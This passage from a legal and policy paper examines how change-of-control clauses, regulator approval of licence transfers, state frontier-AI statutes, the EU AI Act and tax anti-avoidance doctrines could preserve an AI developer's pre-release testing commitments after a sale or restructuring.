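The bond version, which lenders call a poison put, lets bondholders sell their bonds back to the company when control changes, usually at 101% of face value. They want this right because a buyer may borrow heavily to pay for the takeover, which makes the company's existing debt riskier.

Suppose a company has $1 billion of bonds that pay 5% a year and have five years left. Similar companies now have to pay 8%, so the bonds trade at about 88% of face value. When a buyer takes control, every holder will prefer to sell the bonds back at 101% of face value, and the company will need $1.01 billion at once. If it borrows the money at 8%, its annual interest rises from $50 million to $80.8 million, or $154 million more over five years. It also pays holders $10 million above face value.

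The buyer may need a bank to guarantee the money in advance. *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc* (Strine, 2013) describes such an offer from Morgan Stanley, with a 1% commitment fee and a further 2% of any new bonds issued to repay the old ones. Those fees come to $30.3 million and bring the total cost of the put to about $194 million, before adjusting for the years over which the interest falls due.

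If the same bonds traded at 105, no sensible holder would sell them back at 101, and the buyer would pay only the commitment fee of about $10 million. The deterrent therefore depends on the state of the bond market. Gibson Dunn (2009), a law firm, warned that a put could be "devastating" when a company's debt trades at a deep discount and new financing is scarce. This dependence on the market makes repayment a poor consequence for a safety trigger, since interest rates have no bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

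Bonds from financially stronger companies often require early repayment only if a change of control and a cut in the company's credit rating both occur. If the buyer keeps the company creditworthy, no early repayment is due.

### When shareholders replace the board

Control can also change without anyone buying the company, because shareholders can vote out the directors. A proxy put gives lenders a right to repayment if newcomers replace a majority of the board. The test is usually whether "continuing directors" still form a majority, meaning those in office at a set date plus any newcomers they have approved. Under an ordinary proxy put, the sitting board can prevent repayment by approving the newcomers.

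Under a dead-hand put, a director who joined the board through a contested election, or the threat of one, does not count as continuing even if the old board approves. Only the lenders can waive the consequence. Both kinds of put help directors keep their jobs, because shareholders who want a new board may vote for the old one to avoid a financial crisis.

Amylin, a maker of diabetes drugs, had $575 million of notes with an ordinary proxy put and a bank loan with a dead-hand put. In 2009 Carl Icahn's fund and another investor, Eastbourne, each nominated five candidates for Amylin's twelve-seat board. If six or more won, Amylin might have to repay as much as $915 million, but it had about $817 million in cash and short-term investments. Lamb (2009), in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, had to decide whether the board could keep the put in the notes from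 being triggered.

The trustee for the noteholders argued that directors could not "approve" candidates while campaigning against them. Lamb, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, disagreed. A board can formally consent to a candidate without recommending that anyone vote for them, provided it believes in good faith that the candidate's election would not materially harm the company or its shareholders. On the trustee's reading, no contested election could have changed the board's majority during the life of the notes without triggering the put, and Lamb suggested that such a term might be unenforceable. He did not decide whether Amylin's board had approved the candidates for proper reasons.

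The court never ruled on the dead-hand put, because the bank lenders agreed to waive it. Their fee was 0.5% of the outstanding loan, or about $625,000 on $125 million, payable only if the election triggered the clause. The dissidents had also cut their combined slates to five candidates, one fewer than the trigger required. Two of those candidates won seats, and the chairman and lead director lost theirs, according to Goodwin Procter's *San Antonio Decision Instructive for Boards on Impinging Shareholder Franchise* (2009).

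Before approving the notes, Amylin's directors asked their lawyers whether any terms were unusual. The lawyers said no, and nobody mentioned the put. The court found that the directors had not breached their duty of care, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. In *Prediction Protection*, Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher (2009) read the outcome as confirming that Delaware courts will not require directors to predict the future.

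The SandRidge board had a weaker case. The hedge fund TPG-Axon held 7% of SandRidge, an oil and gas company whose shares had fallen from about $68 to under $6. The fund asked the other shareholders to replace all seven directors. The board warned that this could force SandRidge to offer to buy back $4.3 billion of notes at 101% of face value, and called that an "extreme, risky and unnecessary financial burden". The board could have prevented this by approving the fund's candidates, but it would not decide whether to approve them.

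After a shareholder sued and the court set a hearing, the board changed its account and said that few noteholders would sell, because the notes were trading above 101. The notes had also been trading above 101 when the board issued its first warning. Strine ruled that directors may refuse approval only if the rivals pose a real threat to the company, for instance because they lack integrity or plan something that would endanger its ability to pay its creditors. Directors may not refuse just because they believe they are the better candidates. He barred the board from campaigning against the change until it approved the rivals, and the ruling seems to have pushed the board to settle, according to CAIA, an association for investment professionals.

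The third case, *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. Ballantine* (2014), concerned Healthways, a health-services company that had agreed to a dead-hand put in a bank loan. A pension fund sued the directors for accepting the term and the lender, SunTrust, for helping them breach their duties. The defendants replied that nobody had triggered the put, so it had harmed no one. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claims because a put can deter shareholders from starting a contest. The parties later settled, so the ruling establishes only that such a claim can go forward. Lenders still have a reason to be careful, since a bank that insists on a dead-hand put may now have to defend a lawsuit.

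### What directors may agree to

The courts in the three decisions did not order any director to pay damages for agreeing to a put, and a board that takes proper advice is probably safe from such an order. But directors have to know the term is there. One SandRidge director testified that he did not know about the put until the contest began. Lamb told boards to be "especially solicitous" of their duties when they accept terms that discourage contests, as quoted in Hunton's *Continuing Director Change in Control Provisions*. Strine hoped that a public company would accept a proxy put only after hard bargaining and for a clear economic advantage.

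Alder's directors would meet the same objection if they agreed to a safety trigger that applied whenever shareholders replaced the board. Their concern for safety might be sincere, but the trigger would also protect their jobs. They also might not be able to refuse to approve new directors because the public would be less safe. Lamb wrote that directors deciding on approval had no obligation to consider the noteholders' interests, and a court might treat the public's interests the same way. The directors could argue instead that releasing an untested model would harm Alder itself. In a 2000 case about the retailer Hills Stores, the court accepted a board's refusal to approve a dissident whose takeover offer lacked committed financing. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose, would have more freedom to consider safety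 directly.

A less entrenching design would let the newcomers switch off the trigger themselves by signing the testing rule. Shareholders could then elect anyone willing to keep the promise, and the old directors would gain no advantage over their rivals.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI used a change-of-control clause against a customer, the coding tool Cursor, which offered its users models from several developers, including OpenAI. On 14 August, SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor.

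OpenAI wrote that its agreement with Cursor gave it "a limited time window to cancel it after a change of control". The purchase triggered this option, which OpenAI could waive by doing nothing. OpenAI gave the maximum notice allowed, 76 days, and proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but receive no new ones.

OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with the company after Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted in court that xAI trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026). OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms. The change-of-control clause let OpenAI act on the new owner's record, when otherwise it would probably have had to wait for a breach.

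Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. The cutoff would have been incomplete. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts for chat and some coding tasks, but not for autocomplete or background agents. Anthropic said it would increase the computing capacity for its models in Cursor.

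On 12 November OpenAI extended access instead of ending it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and gives more developers access to Astra, its most capable model. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* calls the new safeguards too vague to show how they would prevent another dispute.

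The trigger seems to have given OpenAI a chance to renegotiate, and stricter terms of use may be more useful than a cutoff that most of Cursor's users would hardly have noticed. But OpenAI had commercial reasons both to withhold its models from a rival and to sell them through a popular tool. Outsiders cannot tell how much safety influenced either decision, and only OpenAI had a say in whether to cancel.

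### Five consequences for Alder

Suppose Alder's contract with its lead investor specifies what happens if control of the company is sold, and the shareholders sell control while the new model is still waiting for the outside evaluator. The contract could require a pause on releases, a fresh evaluation, the loss of a licence, the loss of computing power, or a payment.

A pause on releases suits this sale because a court could enforce it against Alder, which still has the weights. The pause should last until the new owner has signed the testing rule and the evaluator has confirmed the safeguards. A fixed pause of 90 days would be weak because the new owner could wait and then have the board repeal the testing policy. Alder could still use the model internally during the pause unless the contract prohibited it.

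Fresh outside evaluation adds little for the new model, since the first evaluation is still pending. It would be more useful for models Alder has already released. The sale does not change their weights, but the new owner might dismiss the security team or give its own engineers access. The evaluator should therefore examine safeguards and staffing, but need not repeat every test of what the model can do. The contract should name the evaluator, or the new owner could choose a lenient one.

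Losing a licence matters only if Alder depends on something it does not own. If the investor held patents on part of Alder's training method, the investor could end the licence when the sale happened and hinder development of the next model. But the finished model would still run, and a lawsuit over its use could take years.

Losing its cloud service would affect Alder much faster, because Cedar, the supplier, could cut it off without going to court. But the new owner might move the weights to its own data centres. SpaceX had large computing facilities when it bought Cursor, so a similar threat from a cloud company would have been fairly weak. Cedar would also lose a major customer, so it might prefer to waive its rights. An abrupt cutoff would also hurt Alder's users, so the contract should give them a notice period, as Cursor's did.

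A payment would fall mainly on the sellers. If Alder owed $200 million on a sale, a buyer who valued the company at $2 billion would offer $1.8 billion. Some shareholders might then refuse to sell, but if the sale went ahead, the new owner could release the model without following the testing rule. A deposit would be better. The buyer could place $200 million with a neutral party and recover it after following the rule for two years. The sum would need to bear some relation to the likely harm from a breach, because courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment that serves only as a penalty.

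The pause should be the main consequence, with the deposit as a backup. Neither depends on a supplier being willing to give up revenue.

### Good buyers, paid waivers and partial control

One objection is that triggers deter good buyers along with bad ones. Alder may be short of money, and a larger company with better security could be a safer owner. A trigger that applied to every buyer would make that sale harder. The bonds with two events suggest exempting any buyer that preserves what the trigger protects. A careful buyer loses little if it can end the pause by signing the testing rule and passing an evaluation.

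Such a buyer may still worry that the evaluator will be slow or raise its fees once Alder cannot release anything without it. The contract could set the fees in advance and, if the evaluator misses a deadline, allow Alder to replace it with another from an agreed list. It should not let Alder release the model automatically when the deadline passes, because that would give the new owner a reason to obstruct the tests.

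Waivers are a more serious problem. Amylin's lenders gave up their dead-hand put for a small fee, which was reasonable because they cared only about repayment. Alder's lead investor has an even stronger reason to waive, because it is probably one of the shareholders selling to the new owner. It would receive more money if the trigger were waived, and it would have no stake in Alder after the sale. The power to waive should belong to a party that gains nothing from the deal, such as a safety nonprofit with its own funding. Banning payments for waivers and requiring published reasons would also help.

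Triggers also miss changes that fall short of the defined event. Amylin's dissidents removed its chairman without triggering either put. Companies can also start working together before a purchase closes, as SpaceX and Cursor did. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor under a partnership that required it to pay $10 billion if it did not buy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk's AI business released Grok 4.5, a model "trained alongside Cursor", in July. OpenAI ended its own partnership with Cursor only after the purchase had closed.

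A trigger for Alder could deal with some of these gaps by including options and smaller shareholdings:

> If any person acquires 25% or more of Alder's votes, the power to appoint a majority of its directors, or an option to obtain either, Alder will not release a Covered Model until:
> (a) that person has agreed in writing to follow the Testing Rule; and
> (b) the Evaluator has confirmed the model's safeguards after the acquisition.
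> If any person acquires 10% or more of Alder's votes, Alder will not weaken the Testing Rule for two years.
> Only the Safety Trustee may waive this clause. It must publish its reasons and may not accept payment.

The nonprofit would be the "Safety Trustee", and the contract should give it the right to sue, since the investor may have left. The clause does not mention continuing directors, so shareholders can elect a new board without triggering a pause. A dissident investor with 7% of the votes, like the one at SandRidge, could win every seat and have no obligations under the clause. The new board could then repeal the testing policy, unless Alder had promised elsewhere to keep it.

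The 10% rule would cover an investor who gained influence well short of control, but not a supplier like Cedar, whose power comes mainly from the computing it provides. The clause also would not apply if Alder's founder left and the next chief executive cared less about testing, because nobody would have acquired anything.

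## Regulator approval of transfers, and what AI laws require

A change-of-control trigger exists only if someone has negotiated it, but in some licensed industries a statute requires the regulator's consent before a licence can pass to a new holder. The regulator can attach conditions to its consent, and the buyer has to accept them because it needs the licence to operate.

### Nuclear plants

Section 184 of the US Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence, "directly or indirectly", without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The ban covers transfers of control, so it also applies when someone buys the company that holds the licence. Roche's merger with BioVeris, in which the Meso companies had no say, would have needed consent under a rule like this.

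Under the NRC's regulation on transfers, 10 CFR 50.80, the application describes the buyer's identity, technical skills and finances in much the same detail as an application for a new licence. The NRC gives public notice, and people with a stake in the outcome can ask for a hearing. It then decides whether the buyer is qualified to hold the licence and whether the transfer complies with the law. If it approves, it issues an order with any conditions and amends the licence to name the new holder. The rest of the licence stays in force, so the buyer takes on the existing safety limits without renegotiation.

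The sale of Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, shows how a regulator can attach conditions to a transfer. In November 2019 its owner, Entergy, and the decommissioning company Holtec applied to transfer the licences so that Holtec could dismantle the plant after it closed. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the transfer a year later. Holtec had to prove before the sale that it had the required insurance, and the approval would lapse if the companies did not complete the sale within a year. The commission also kept the power to rescind or change the approval after a hearing. Entergy shut the last reactor in April 2021 and completed the sale on 28 May.

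New York State had asked for a hearing because it doubted that Holtec had enough money to finish the work. The NRC refused in January 2021, and the state sued. The state settled in April, and Holtec promised to keep at least $400 million in the decommissioning fund for ten years. By suing, the state got a stronger financial promise than it had got from the NRC. But because the sale needed the NRC's approval, the state learned of it in advance and had a decision to challenge.

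### Broadcasters and banks

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act similarly bans transfers of radio and television licences unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". This standard gives the FCC much more discretion than the NRC, which mainly asks whether the buyer is qualified. But the FCC may not reject a buyer because it would prefer a different one.

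The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 requires anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank to notify its regulator 60 days ahead. The regulator can object on grounds that include the buyer's finances, competence and integrity. If it does not object within the notice period, which it can extend, the purchase may go ahead. This default protects buyers from a slow regulator, but it would be dangerous for an untested AI model because a missed deadline would count as consent.

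### The clause New York dropped

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires a regulator to approve a transfer. New York came closest to making a developer's duties transfer with the model.

The RAISE bill introduced in the New York State Assembly in 2025 applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. If the developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the buyer became the large developer. Birch, the company that buys Alder's weights, would have taken on the bill's duties even if it had never trained a model. It would have needed a written safety protocol and a yearly outside audit, and it could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable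 risk of critical harm.

The clause had two weaknesses. Birch would have inherited the state's requirements but not Alder's own promise, so its protocol could have left out Alder's evaluator. The clause was also easy to avoid because it applied only if the seller kept no rights. If Alder had kept a right to use the model for research, Birch would not have become the large developer. Alder would still have had to meet the bill's safety standard before the sale, since the bill treated making a model available to a third party as deployment. But the bill would not have governed what Birch did next.

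The clause was still in the bill that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed the original text and replaced it with text that has no such clause.

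Hochul's stated complaint was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and it did not single out transfers. New York may have dropped the transfer clause simply because it adopted California's definitions, which never included one.

### Whether Birch is a developer

The replacement text from the New York State Senate adopts SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations). If Birch only runs Alder's weights, it has not trained a model and falls outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the New York definition as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models. Birch could therefore sell access to Alder's model without having to publish a safety framework or a transparency report, or to report a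 serious accident.

A buyer that has already trained a frontier model of its own is a frontier developer, so it must publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model". That phrase is not limited to models the developer trained itself. The statutes therefore apply to an established rival that buys Alder's model but not to a newcomer that buys it, even though the newcomer probably has less experience with safeguards.

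Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, makes the question harder. Suppose Alder used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model and Birch uses another 10^24 to fine-tune it. The statutes count the original training run and any later fine-tuning together. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes California's count as cumulative. The tuned model's total is therefore 2.01 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Birch has also trained it, in an ordinary sense of the word.

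But California's and New York's definitions of a developer also require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. Birch itself has used only 1% of that amount, so it is probably not a frontier developer. This reading also fits the California Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On the broader reading, a startup that slightly adjusted a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer. A court could still prefer the broader reading, since SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally.

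Birch's position is less secure in Illinois. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the General Assembly passed in 2026 as Senate Bill 315, covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It does not expressly require that person to have supplied all the computing power, so the attorney general could argue that Alder's training run counts towards Birch's total.

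Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, Alder would not have been the developer of a modified version of its model that an unaffiliated company created. The other company would have been the developer if it met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". The enacted definition omits these sentences. They would have protected Alder from responsibility for Birch's changes but would not have settled whose computing counted.

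By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It could try to close the gap by proposing to add anyone who acquires a frontier model's weights. However, SB 53 requires the department to aim the definition at developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a company that buys its model may not fit that description.

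### The revenue test and a new spin-off

Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue test as California and New York to decide which developers are "large" and so must publish and follow a framework. All three states count the revenue of the developer "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year.

Suppose Alder's group earned $800 million in 2026. On 1 March 2027, Alder moves its research division into a new company, Rowan, which starts training a frontier model. While Alder owns Rowan, the two are affiliates, so the group's 2026 revenue counts and Rowan is a large developer from the start.

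On 1 June Alder spins off Rowan by distributing all of Rowan's shares to Alder's shareholders. If nobody controls both companies afterwards, they are no longer affiliates. Rowan did not exist in 2026 and had no revenue that year, so on the most natural reading it stops being large. In 2028 the test uses Rowan's 2027 revenue. If Rowan had revenue of $300 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028, it would become large again on 1 January 2029, nineteen months after the spin-off.

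This assumes the test counts only a developer's current affiliates. The statutes do not specify when two companies must be affiliated, and an attorney general could argue that Rowan's work belonged to an $800 million group in 2026. That argument is hard to square with the text. New York's ownership disclosure rules mention a company's "predecessors", but its revenue test does not, which suggests the legislature knew how to include them.

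The attorney general would have an easier case if Alder's founder held most of the votes in both companies, since common control would make them affiliates. New York and Illinois also count a "group of persons acting in concert" as a "person". If Alder and Rowan kept planning their training runs together, the state might try to treat them as one developer.

Rowan would keep some duties even while it was not large. Because it trains a frontier model, it must report serious incidents, publish a basic transparency report, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Alder had given Rowan only a finished model, Rowan, like Birch, would have none of these duties.

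The revenue test works better when a large company buys a small developer. If a company with $10 billion in revenue bought a developer with $20 million, the developer would immediately count as large.

New York's original test would also have covered Rowan sooner. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced a test based on computing costs with the revenue test. Under the 2025 bill, Rowan would have become a large developer after spending $100 million on training, regardless of its revenue. It would also have had to publish a safety protocol before starting a training run that would take it past that amount. A spending test seems better suited to research companies, because an expensive model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

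### Filing a notice of the transfer

New York replaced its transfer clause with a disclosure rule that is much weaker. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially. Illinois has almost the same rule, with yearly renewal, while SB 53 has no equivalent.

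The statement is most informative about a share sale. The text reproduced in Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. If Alder's shareholders sold to a new owner, the office would learn who that was. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, so an investor could buy 49% of one without being named.

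The office would learn less from the sale to Birch. Alder would have to renew its statement, but the statement would not have to name the model's buyer or give the terms of the sale. Birch would file nothing, because it is not a large frontier developer. If Alder instead licensed a copy of the weights to Birch and kept ownership, Alder might not have to renew its statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, in addition to any unpaid fees.

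The penalty provision refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a required filing. A prosecutor might try to use this provision against Birch, but the Act does not define a large frontier model, and the duty to file applies only to large developers.

The office could improve the rule without new legislation, because it can require further information in the statement and has broad power to make regulations. It could ask a seller to name anyone who received the weights and to attach any testing terms that the recipient accepted. The disclosure would not stop a sale, but it would show whether the recipient had agreed to Alder's testing rule.

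### Modified models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act deals with modified systems more directly. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on a system already on the market or substantially modifies it. The provider is responsible for meeting most of the Act's requirements.

General-purpose models like Alder's have separate rules. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission wrote that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Alder's model, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and Birch's fine-tuning is far below it. The Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold at the time, and a company that did pass it would be responsible only for its own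 changes.

The Commission's test is clearer than the American definitions because it compares the modification with the original model. But it measures how much computing the modification used, not its effect on the model. A little fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so Birch could make the model much riskier without becoming its provider.

If Birch sells the model unchanged, the Act is less likely than the American statutes to leave nobody responsible. Its definition of a provider covers a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Birch didn't develop the model or have it developed, but Alder did, and Alder remains the provider if it supplied the model to the European market. If Alder clearly excluded that market and Birch then built the model into a product sold there, the guidelines would treat Birch as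 the provider.

### Licensing AI developers

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that the United States license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Their framework made the licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. It contained no rule for cases where a licensed developer sold a model or changed owners. A more recent U.S. House bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, would license the outside bodies that assess the largest developers' safety frameworks.

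New York's disclosure statement already has the outward form of a licence, since a large developer may not operate without one. The difference is that the statute gives the office no power to reject a new owner. Adding that power would require little new text, for example:

> No person may run or release a Covered Model without a licence.
> No person may acquire control of a licence holder, or receive a copy of a Covered Model's weights, without the regulator's written consent.
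> The regulator must consent if that person can meet the licence conditions and has accepted them in writing.

The first sentence is essential because voiding a transfer does not remove the buyer's copy of the model. A company that bought a nuclear plant without approval could not lawfully run it, and the plant would be large and visible. Birch, however, could keep using its copy of the weights even after a ruling that the sale was invalid, so the regulator needs a separate offence of running the model without a licence. Even that offence would do little if Birch moved the weights to a country that did not enforce it.

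Under this provision, the share sale, the sale to Birch and the outsourcing to a cloud partner would all need the regulator's consent. If the regulator had written the outside evaluation into Alder's licence, each recipient would have to accept that condition. The rival that hires Alder's team would need consent only if it also received the weights. The rival's next model would need its own licence, whose conditions might not include Alder's evaluator.

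### Delay, political pressure and capture

Approval can take a year, as it did for the owners of Indian Point, even though the plant was already closing. A frontier model may be out of date by then, and a developer short of money might fail while waiting. Delay can also make the public less safe if the proposed buyer has better security than the seller. A deadline would help if the applicant could ask a court for a decision when the regulator missed it.

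A government can also use its power to approve transfers to obtain things unrelated to the licence's purpose. In September 2024 Paramount, which owned the television network CBS, and the film company Skydance applied to the FCC to transfer CBS's broadcast licences as part of their merger. President Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount settled for $16 million in July 2025. The FCC approved the transfer later that month by two votes to one, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes.

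Paramount said the lawsuit was unrelated to the approval. Even if that is true, the promises about bias show that a regulator can use a public-interest test to influence what a licence holder publishes. An administration with the same power over AI developers could demand changes to how a model answers political questions. The NRC's narrower test is a better starting point, because a regulator that may consider only whether a buyer can meet safety conditions has less leverage to demand other concessions. A determined official could still delay a decision without giving the real reason.

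A slower danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. In American trucking, for example, a company generally needed a federal certificate for its routes until Congress loosened the rules in 1980, and existing carriers could oppose a newcomer's application. The certificates became so valuable that companies bought and sold them. Established AI developers could similarly argue that a smaller buyer was unqualified to hold Alder's model, and the regulator might depend on those developers for technical advice.

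New York's office will also recover its operating costs from the large developers. They cannot refuse to pay, which limits their influence, but the office will deal repeatedly with the same few companies. Allowing outside evaluators and safety groups to request a hearing would expose the regulator to other views, but it would also slow each approval.

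## Treating a series of transactions as one

A rule that applies only to large transfers gives a company a reason to make several small ones. If Alder transfers its code, engineers, computing capacity and model weights to one recipient in stages, a promise about selling the business might never apply.

Since the 1930s, US tax courts have developed two doctrines for dealing with similar arrangements. The business-purpose doctrine lets a court disregard a step that only changes the tax. The step-transaction doctrine lets it treat several linked steps as a single transaction.

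### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the 1928 tax statute did not tax shares that an owner received in a corporate reorganisation. Its definition of a reorganisation included a transfer of assets to a company that the same owner controlled.

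According to the Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Gregory had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware on 18 September 1928. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. Averill never did any other business.

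The tax commissioner ignored Averill and taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her the full sale price as a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, but an appeals court and then the Supreme Court sided with the commissioner.

The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. Setting Gregory's motive aside, it asked whether she had carried out a reorganisation within the meaning of the statute. The Court reasoned that the statute covered plans to reorganise a business, and that her transaction was "an operation having no business or corporate purpose". Averill was a valid company, but its only function was to pass the shares to Gregory.

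Suppose Alder transferred its weights to a new company, which gave them to Birch and dissolved a week later. A court that followed *Gregory* could treat Alder as having given Birch the weights itself. The series of small transfers is harder to challenge because each step has a real effect. The engineers work for the recipient, and the leased computing runs the recipient's models. Proof that Alder wanted to escape its testing promise would not be enough, since the Court in *Gregory* disregarded motive.

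### The test Congress enacted

Later courts developed the economic substance doctrine, which *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) traces to *Gregory*. Under this doctrine, a transaction must do something besides save tax, but courts disagreed about how to test this. Congress settled the test in section 7701(o) of the tax code, added by the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Federal income tax savings do not count towards either requirement.

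A taxpayer who fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if it did not disclose the transaction. The penalty is strict, so good faith is no defence. Hodes and Silva (2026), in *Codified Economic Substance*, report that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) relaxed its internal procedures for using the doctrine in 2022. The IRS has since invoked it in several prominent disputes, and Hani and Tebbs think these uses significantly strain the statute's text.

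Much of the argument is about the word "relevant". Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction to which the doctrine "is relevant", and Congress left courts to decide when that is. In *Patel*, a case about small insurance companies that businesses set up for themselves, the National Association of Manufacturers (2024) argued that a court must decide relevance before it applies the two-part test, because otherwise the doctrine would be relevant whenever a transaction failed the test and the word would add nothing. The doctrine's limits were still in dispute in May 2026, when the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) argued that it has no bearing on a choice between options that the tax code allows.

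A similar test for Alder would ask whether its transfers had any real effect or purpose apart from escaping the testing promise. They probably did, because the recipient paid for what it got and Alder needed the money. Congress's test would catch sham transfers, but Alder's investor needs a rule that treats a series of genuine transactions as one, as the step-transaction doctrine does. Sancilio (2013) argues in *Clarifying or Codifying* that the 2010 law left the doctrine's status uncertain, though courts continue to use it.

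### Three tests for linked steps

The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's explanation that if a taxpayer wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the detour changes the tax, the court may ignore the stops. Courts have used one of three tests to decide whether the steps belong together.

Under the binding-commitment test, a court combines steps only if someone was legally bound to take the later ones when the first took place. The test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone had moved part of its business into a new company and offered its shareholders about 57% of the new company's shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted the two offers to count as one, which would have made the first tax-free. The Supreme Court refused because nothing had obliged the company to make the second offer. California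 Tax Lawyer (2002) reports that most courts consider such a requirement far too rigid.

The end-result test combines steps that the parties intended from the start as parts of one transaction. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), the juice company Minute Maid bought the shares of Tenco, a coffee company, and merged Tenco into itself some months later. Although Minute Maid had not promised to carry out the merger, the Court of Claims treated the purchase and the merger as one reorganisation because it inferred that Minute Maid had planned the merger all along.

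Under the mutual-interdependence test, a court combines steps if one would have been fruitless without the others. The Tax Court applied this test in *American Bantam Car v. Commissioner* (1948). Investors had put a car factory into a new company in return for its shares, and later gave some of those shares to underwriters who had sold other stock to the public. The court treated the two steps separately because the first would have made sense even if the underwriters had sold nothing.

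The choice of test can decide a case. In 1973 McDonald's merged with companies that ran some of its restaurants and gave the companies' owners McDonald's shares. The owners sold nearly all of these shares about six months later. The Tax Court treated the merger and the sale as separate, partly because the owners had never been bound to sell. In 1982 a federal appeals court reversed the Tax Court because the owners had wanted cash from the start and would not have agreed to the merger without a way to sell the shares.

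### UV Industries and its bondholders

Lenders faced a similar problem in their own contracts. A bond contract usually lets the borrower pass its debt to a company that buys "all or substantially all" of its assets. If the borrower sells everything without passing on the debt, it must repay its lenders.

In the Second Circuit's *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank* (1982), a company called UV Industries had sold itself in pieces. Its shareholders approved the plan on 26 March 1979, and three buyers had taken everything by the end of November:

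| Part of UV | Buyer | Share of UV's assets (book value) | Share of 1978 operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | A subsidiary of Reliance Electric | 44% | 81% |
| Oil and gas | Mostly Tenneco | 5% | 6% |
| Brass and mining | Sharon Steel | 34% | 13% |
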